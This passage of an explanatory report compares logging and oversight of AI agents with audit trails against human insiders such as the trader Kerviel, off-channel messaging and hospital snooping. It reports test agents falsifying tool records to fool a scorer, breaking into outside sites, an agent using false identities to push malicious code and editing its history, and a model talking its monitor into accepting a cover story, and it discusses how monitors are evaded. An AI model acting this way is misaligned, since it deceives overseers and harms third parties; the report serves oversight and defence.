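The public list of incidents is also incomplete. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, mentions a case in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose the case until Reuters reported it. Delays calculated from published cases therefore leave out incidents that companies have not disclosed and any that nobody has found.

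### Falsified records in the OpenAI case

The clearest evidence about agents that tamper with their own records comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, finding that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

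Many of the agents had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed, an agent had faked tool records to show commands or results that differed from what had actually happened.

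The agents were trying to deceive a monitor they had only imagined, since OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading the transcripts. They very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, although they often discussed how to get past automated security checks. Some also considered erasing earlier entries, but the investigators saw none succeed.

These agents were evasive in one respect, since they deliberately tried to falsify a record they expected to be checked. This matters even though the target was a scorer and not a person, because software will read most agent records first, if anyone reads them at all. An agent that has learned to fool an automated reader has learned most of what it needs to avoid human attention.

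The falsified records were still easy to spot. All the ones investigators found were small tests, and one displayed the word "SPOOFTEST" in place of a normal result. The agents also left their reasoning unaltered, and the transcripts still showed them preparing the fakes. The agents often discussed openly in their reasoning what they were doing, so a monitor reading it could have found their own account of the falsification.

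But Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler falsification. Their records were also incomplete, partly because technical resets had removed pieces of many transcripts. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. And they could not question or rerun the main model involved, so they could not do the kind of experiment that changed Anthropic's mind.

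The records were also far too long for three investigators to read in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They found that it made errors they did not catch for some time, and that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, much like Anthropic's offline monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

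The faked tool records are another reason for the bank to compare its gateway log with the payment network's record, because an agent that controls the machine its tools run on may be able to change what that machine reports.

### What the incidents say about evasive agents

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, which show that even openly recorded misconduct can go unread for months. If the arrangements in place before July could miss an agent that wrote down what it was doing, they would almost certainly have missed one that hid it. But the incidents can't be used to estimate how often the newer monitors would catch an evasive agent, because none of the four models was trying to get past them.

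Anthropic's searches could find only incidents that left recognisable signs, so they would have missed any agent that successfully hid its actions. The lack of concealment among known cases is therefore weak evidence that no agent hid its actions in the rest of the 481 million transcripts.

The AISI incident, which Anthropic's assessment does not cover, involved more deliberate deception. According to AISI, an agent created false identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code. The agent hid its intentions from an outsider, but AISI does not report that it tried to hide anything from AISI's own staff. The records were good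 enough to reconstruct the whole episode, including the edits.

So far, only Anthropic has concluded that nothing was concealed in the four Anthropic incidents. It has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerned the use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

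All these incidents happened in tests, so they are limited evidence about commercial use. No bank or hospital had bought the agents involved, so no customer could demand that anyone read the logs. The testers had also switched off safeguards that customers normally get. A bank's agent would face more filters than these models did, and its tasks would rarely require breaking into anything. But Anthropic and OpenAI have far more expertise in reading transcripts than most of their customers, and they still left many transcripts unread.

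### The monitoring that followed

By the end of August, Anthropic had installed a classifier that monitors its internal cyber tests in real time. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. After the replay exposed the weakness in its offline monitor, Anthropic added another classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these and began working to make the original monitor harder to persuade.

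It put a similar classifier into higher-risk training, with changes intended to avoid teaching the model to evade it. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid the flags rather than the behaviour. Training on the model's reasoning carries the same risk, and Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its runs before overhauling its training systems in the spring. Such a mistake could make later logs less informative even if they are complete.

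OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its "Astra-class" models, the requirement also covers all inference (running a model rather than training it) in which the model can use tools. Serious alerts now page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

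OpenAI also calculated that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had already used such monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI reviewed the transcripts with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident.

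AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test runs, and is checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

All three organisations present these changes mainly as responses to the incidents, though OpenAI also cites its models' growing abilities. None attributes the changes to customers' compliance requirements or a regulator's order. Customers' wishes may still have had some influence, since a company that sells agents to banks doesn't want a reputation for agents that break into other companies. But companies had that same concern all year, and it had not been enough to get the transcripts read.

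Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to watch the models' reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, and to stop any run that goes outside its permitted scope. A regulated buyer can put similar pressure on a vendor, but many compliance rules require only that records exist, whereas Anthropic asked for someone to watch them and act on them.

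## How audit logs have fared against dishonest employees and intruders

Dishonest employees have often deceived their organisations for months, even in industries that require detailed records. None of the AI incidents of 2026 is known to involve an agent that did this, so the employee cases are the best available evidence of how well logs work against someone who knows what they contain and plans around them.

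### A trader who knew when the checks ran

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet €49 billion that share prices would rise. The bank closed the bet within three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the roughly €1.5 billion Kerviel had made on earlier secret bets. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's own inspectors, explains how he hid these bets from systems that recorded his trades.

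The bank limited Kerviel's whole desk to €125 million of market risk. He appeared to stay within that limit by offsetting real trades with false ones. For example, if he bought €1 billion of index futures, contracts that gain value when a share index rises, he could enter a false sale of the same size. The bank's software would then add the two together and show almost no risk. The inspectors counted 947 false trades of this kind.

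Kerviel also had to hide his profits, which were far too large for the trading he was supposed to be doing. In March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 each and selling them at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million. He also entered at least nine false corrections to the value of his portfolio. The bank meant only trading assistants to make such corrections, but its software let traders make them too.

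The bank would have discovered a false trade as soon as it asked the other party to confirm it, so Kerviel entered false trades that the bank wouldn't check for a while, cancelled them before the check, and entered new ones. If a trade had a distant start date, the bank sought confirmation only a few days before that date. If the other party was one of the bank's subsidiaries, the bank compared the two sets of accounts once a month. It also checked the corrections only at the end of the month.

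The cancelled trades stayed in the bank's records, which the inspectors later used to find most of the 947. But before the fraud came to light, the bank had no control that examined cancelled trades. The inspectors thought such a control would probably have exposed him.

### Seventy-four alerts

The controls that did exist repeatedly flagged anomalies in Kerviel's trades. Between June 2006 and January 2008, control staff sent emails about 74 separate matters. The inspectors linked 39 of these alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

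| What the control checked | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud | How staff responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk against limits | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring computer problems and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Traders' figures against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations, even improbable ones |
| Trades with missing or mismatched details in two systems | 10 | 9 | Followed the procedure without verifying what he told them |
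| Large changes in account balances | 7 | 0 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Details entered for each trade | 6 | 3 | Followed the procedure without verifying what he told them |
| Accounts of companies within the group | 5 | 5 | Accepted that he had named the wrong trading partner |
| Five other controls | 8 | 8 | Mostly accepted a correction, but one of these alerts exposed the fraud |

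The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedures. Staff were required to resolve discrepancies, and Kerviel usually offered an immediate solution by cancelling or changing the trade. The procedures did not require staff to check whether his explanation was true or to tell a manager about it. One employee later admitted that she hadn't understood the explanation she accepted in January 2008.

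Kerviel varied his methods so that he rarely had to deal with the same people twice. Each team therefore saw a few apparent booking errors, and nobody put all the alerts together. When staff wanted proof, he sent them seven forged emails from supposed trading partners. The bank's email archive had no record of him receiving any of them, so a search would have exposed the forgeries.

The derivatives exchange Eurex also warned the bank, writing to it twice in November 2007 about Kerviel's trading. In one question, it mentioned a purchase of 6,000 contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The bank's compliance department passed on Kerviel's answers, and his manager did not investigate further.

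Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing, but they denied this to police and prosecutors. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* describes a report that doubted whether so many alerts could have escaped his direct superior. The inspectors who found that his superiors had not known worked for the bank, so their account isn't neutral. French courts convicted Kerviel, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

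The dispute matters for agents because the remedy depends on which account is right. Better monitors would have helped if nobody understood the alerts, but would have made little difference if managers tolerated a profitable trader. A bank might be just as tolerant of a profitable agent.

### The copy that survived the cancellation

Eight false contracts exposed Kerviel. He had used them to hide his 2007 profits, and in early January 2008 he changed the trading partner named in them from a subsidiary to an outside broker. On 7 January the bank's daily risk report showed an enormous exposure to that broker, and staff suspected an error. Kerviel cancelled the contracts on 9 January, and the risk team closed the alert the next day.

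But on 8 January the bank had sent a copy of its trade data to the department that calculated how much capital it must hold against possible losses. On 15 January that calculation flagged the same eight contracts. The accountants didn't understand Kerviel's explanations and kept questioning him. He told them on 17 January that his real trading partner was a different institution, and sent a forged email the next day to support this claim. A manager then suggested phoning that institution. The call, planned for Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trades were fictitious.

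The copy and the phone call mattered because Kerviel could no longer change the copy and didn't control the answer to the call. This is good evidence for keeping agents' logs where the agents can't change them, and for comparing those logs with other organisations' records. But the risk team had seen the same eight contracts a week earlier and accepted his cancellation, so the copy would have achieved little if the accountants had been as easy to satisfy.

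The delay was expensive because Kerviel was adding to his position while his colleagues exchanged emails about the eight contracts. He built it up to €49 billion between 2 and 18 January.

The inspectors then searched the bank's other trading activities for the same techniques and warning signs. They examined 315 employees and found no one else who had used Kerviel's methods. Like Anthropic's search of its transcripts, their search could only find misconduct that resembled what they already knew about.

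### Messages that never reached the archive

Société Générale recorded what Kerviel did but failed to recognise it. In the US, many bankers' messages never entered their firms' records. Securities firms must keep their business communications, so they archived email and messages on approved chat systems. But employees also discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and the archives didn't cover those messages, which lawyers call off-channel communications.

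The people responsible for enforcing the rules often broke them too. Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* reports that the SEC found supervisors and senior managers had taken part. The SEC also believed the missing messages had probably deprived it of evidence in other investigations.

The first large penalty came in December 2021, when JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. It had often failed to search employees' own phones when responding to document requests in numerous investigations. The SEC used what it learned from the case to investigate other firms, eventually across the industry. Some firms reported themselves, and Seward & Kissel (2024) describes an investment adviser that paid no penalty because it had reported its own violations, corrected them and helped the SEC investigate someone else.

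An archive can't flag a message it never received. At best it holds indirect signs, such as an email thread that stops when someone suggests continuing by text. Even when someone notices the problem, the firm may not act. Corporate Compliance Insights' *FINRA Following Off-Channel Enforcement* describes a case in which a firm did not keep more than 10,000 messages, although compliance staff had raised the issue.

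The penalties were large for a record-keeping offence. An SEC statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 95 cases and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. Compliance Week put the total at nearly $3.6 billion, including penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

### How quickly enforcement changed

The SEC began to ease its settlement terms in January 2025. According to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, 77 FINRA members settled between 2021 and 2024. Those firms had to hire independent consultants, report employees they disciplined for off-channel messages, and accept closer supervision by FINRA. Firms that settled in January 2025 for similar violations generally avoided all three. The SEC refused to soften the earlier settlements, so FINRA decided to reduce its own follow-up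 requirements.

Later that year the SEC largely stopped bringing such cases, and Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) found that it no longer appeared to be actively pursuing them. The SEC's 2026 statement calls the earlier cases a "misallocation of Commission resources" and says they identified no direct harm to investors. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had scheduled an October proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test for brokers' communications.

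FINRA has continued to punish individuals. It fined and suspended a former Wells Fargo Advisors broker who had used off-channel messages and deleted the evidence, and in 2026 it barred another person from working for any of its member firms.

The SEC's point about harm has some merit, since many of the missing messages were probably routine. But it is hard to show that a missing message harmed anyone without knowing what it said. Regulators who judge record-keeping by the harm they can prove will therefore tend to undervalue it most when records are worst.

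Record-keeping rules can therefore last for decades while the pressure to obey them varies with the regulator's leadership. A bank that buys agent logs mainly to avoid penalties may keep buying them after enforcement weakens, because the systems are already in place. It is less likely to keep paying people to look for activity outside those systems.

Agents can also communicate outside the logged channels, as OpenAI's did with their improvised message board. Unlike bankers with their own phones, though, those agents could write to the board only by using tools. An organisation that records every tool call should therefore have some evidence of an improvised channel, even if nobody recognises it as one.

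### Hospital staff who open patients' files

Hospitals rely on access logs partly because strict access controls could endanger patients. A doctor in an emergency may need the file of a patient they have never met, so many hospitals let staff open far more records than they need on a normal day. Some staff abuse this access to look up relatives, neighbours or celebrities.

The US health department's civil rights office, which enforces HIPAA, described such snooping as a recurring problem, in a statement quoted by The Hospitalist. The office had investigated Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, where security guards had looked through patients' records. Better access controls would have prevented this, since a guard has little reason to read medical files.

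Software can screen a hospital's access log by looking for an innocent reason for each access. For example, an appointment with a doctor explains why that doctor opened the patient's file. In 2011 the computer scientists Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre used this method on a log from the University of Michigan's health system and found explanations for more than 94% of accesses. Software can then prioritize unexplained accesses that look suspicious, such as those where the patient shares the employee's surname or address.

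The remaining accesses can still be too many to investigate. If a hospital recorded a million accesses a week, 6% would be 60,000. Most would probably be legitimate, such as those by a nurse covering for a colleague when nobody had entered the change. Hospitals rarely publish the share of flagged accesses that prove improper, so there is no reliable general figure, and the share depends heavily on how narrow the flagging rules are.

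A bank could screen its agents' refunds the same way, sending a reviewer only those that the shop's records don't explain. This doesn't rely on the agent's own explanation, which may be a lie.

### The warning-email trial

Veeva's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees Unauthorized Access* describes a trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2022, that tested the effect of responding immediately to snooping at a hospital. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission and were not on those patients' care teams. The researchers had a warning email sent to 219 of them on the night of the access, and the other 225 received no warning.

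According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees*, 4 of the 219 employees warned by email snooped again (about 2%), compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). The warning therefore reduced repeat offences by about 95%.

This is the best evidence from logs of human activity that logging can deter misconduct. But the hospital logged both groups, and the log had not stopped any of the 444 employees from improperly opening a file. The difference between the groups came from notifying employees that someone had noticed. A firm that keeps agent logs without reviewing them shouldn't expect a similar effect.

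The trial's registration describes the warned employees as randomly selected, but the published paper in *JAMA Network Open* calls the trial nonrandomised. If selection wasn't random, the groups may have differed before the emails went out, although that is unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 40%. The paper also lists the chief executive of Protenus, which sells this kind of monitoring software, as one of its three authors. The trial covered only one hospital.

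Repeat offences were detected with the same kind of log as first offences, so a warned employee who asked a colleague to open the file, or used someone else's login, might have counted as reformed. Some employees may also have thought they were allowed to look, in which case the email worked by explaining the rule, not by frightening them. This distinction hardly matters for the hospital, but it does for AI agents, because an explanation may correct a mistaken agent without deterring an evasive one.

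### How long intruders go unnoticed

Computer intruders also try to avoid detection, and many know how to alter logs. In the targeted attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intrusion lasted 14 days before the victim learned of it, up from 11 days the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). Mandiant's median in 2011 was 416 days. Detection has improved greatly since then, but part of the drop comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to demand money.

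| Who first told the victim about the intrusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 43% | 52% |
| An outside organisation | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% |

Victims failed to discover almost half of the intrusions themselves, even though many had logs and security staff. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker.

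Intruders who wanted to stay hidden went undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and send money or information home. These workers are probably the closest human parallel to an evasive agent, because they have valid accounts, do real work for their employer and can make most of their activity look ordinary. OpenAI's default 30 days of logs would cover only the last quarter of a 122-day case.

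Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted an average of 393 days. Mandiant warns that organisations that keep logs for only 90 days can't find out how such intruders got in. Even the twelve months of logs that PCI DSS requires for card systems would be slightly too short in an average case. The attackers often used network devices that could not run ordinary security software, and also broke into the software that runs a company's virtual machines.

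Some attackers also cleared system logs or disguised changes to files. Mandiant recommends sending each entry to central storage immediately and raising an alarm if a log unexpectedly stops. Schneier and Kelsey gave similar advice in the 1990s. Companies have a commercial reason to keep good logs, because without them a company may have to assume that the intruder stole everything and tell its customers so.

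Mandiant belongs to Google and sells security services, including help with the problems it describes. Its cases come from organisations that called it in, so they are not a random sample of intrusions. They also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the stealthiest intruders could go undetected for longer than Mandiant reports.

### Where agents are easier to oversee than people

A full trace of an agent's work contains far more than any employer records about its staff. Société Générale's inspectors had to piece together Kerviel's conduct from trades, emails and recorded phone calls. Because of the criminal investigation, they couldn't question his former manager, who had left the bank, or the trading assistant who had entered almost 15% of the false trades.

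Investigators can also rerun an agent from an earlier point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Nobody could return Kerviel to 8 January 2008 to see whether he would have confessed if a colleague had asked a harder question. A bank could give a thousand copies of an agent the chance to hide a loss and count how many did, which it couldn't do with a human trader.

Agents are also easier to replace temporarily. Many banks make traders take holidays, because a trader who must maintain a deception can't safely let a colleague take over. Kerviel cited a family bereavement to avoid taking time off, and his reluctance to do so came up formally four times without leading to an investigation. A bank could hand an agent's unfinished work to a different model at any moment and compare what each one did. The agent couldn't use a personal excuse to avoid the handover, though the second model might miss the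 same things as the first.

Software could also have grouped Kerviel's 74 alerts, which no employee was responsible for reading together. A monitor could easily collect every alert about one agent, but the agent's explanations could still mislead it. Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated, much as Société Générale's staff accepted that Kerviel had made another booking error. Requiring someone to check the explanation against an independent record before closing an alert would help in both cases.

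### Where agents are harder to oversee

Kerviel concealed his activity with false trades, and the inspectors thought that maintaining them was probably a major workload on top of his real job. An agent could do the equivalent in seconds and write a different plausible explanation for every reviewer. A bank with thousands of agents would also have far more records to examine than it had for one trading desk.

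Late discovery does more harm when the culprit acts quickly. Société Générale took 12 days to get from the risk alert to the decisive phone call, which was too slow even for a human trader. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Only automatic limits could stop an agent that moved that fast.

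The hospital emails might also work less well on agents, even those with something to lose. An employee remembers a warning the next day, but an agent that keeps no memory between tasks won't know about it unless someone puts it in its instructions. Instructions can still work, as the no-access notice did in Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7. But that model wasn't trying to hide, so the result is weak evidence of whether a warning would deter an evasive agent or just make it more careful.

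People are also caught without the help of logs. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43% of the workplace frauds it studied, about three times as many as the next most common method. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025. An agent has no spouse or resentful colleague to report it. Customers and suppliers may still complain, but the firm would have to rely on its records to find what an insider would otherwise have revealed.

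Finally, investigators know from long experience what dishonest people want. Hospitals check whether employees share a surname with the patients whose records they open, because people look up their relatives, and a trader's bonus is an obvious reason to hide risk. Nobody has a similarly tested list of what an evasive agent would want. Until someone does, monitors for agents will mostly look for human kinds of misconduct, which agents may have no reason to commit.
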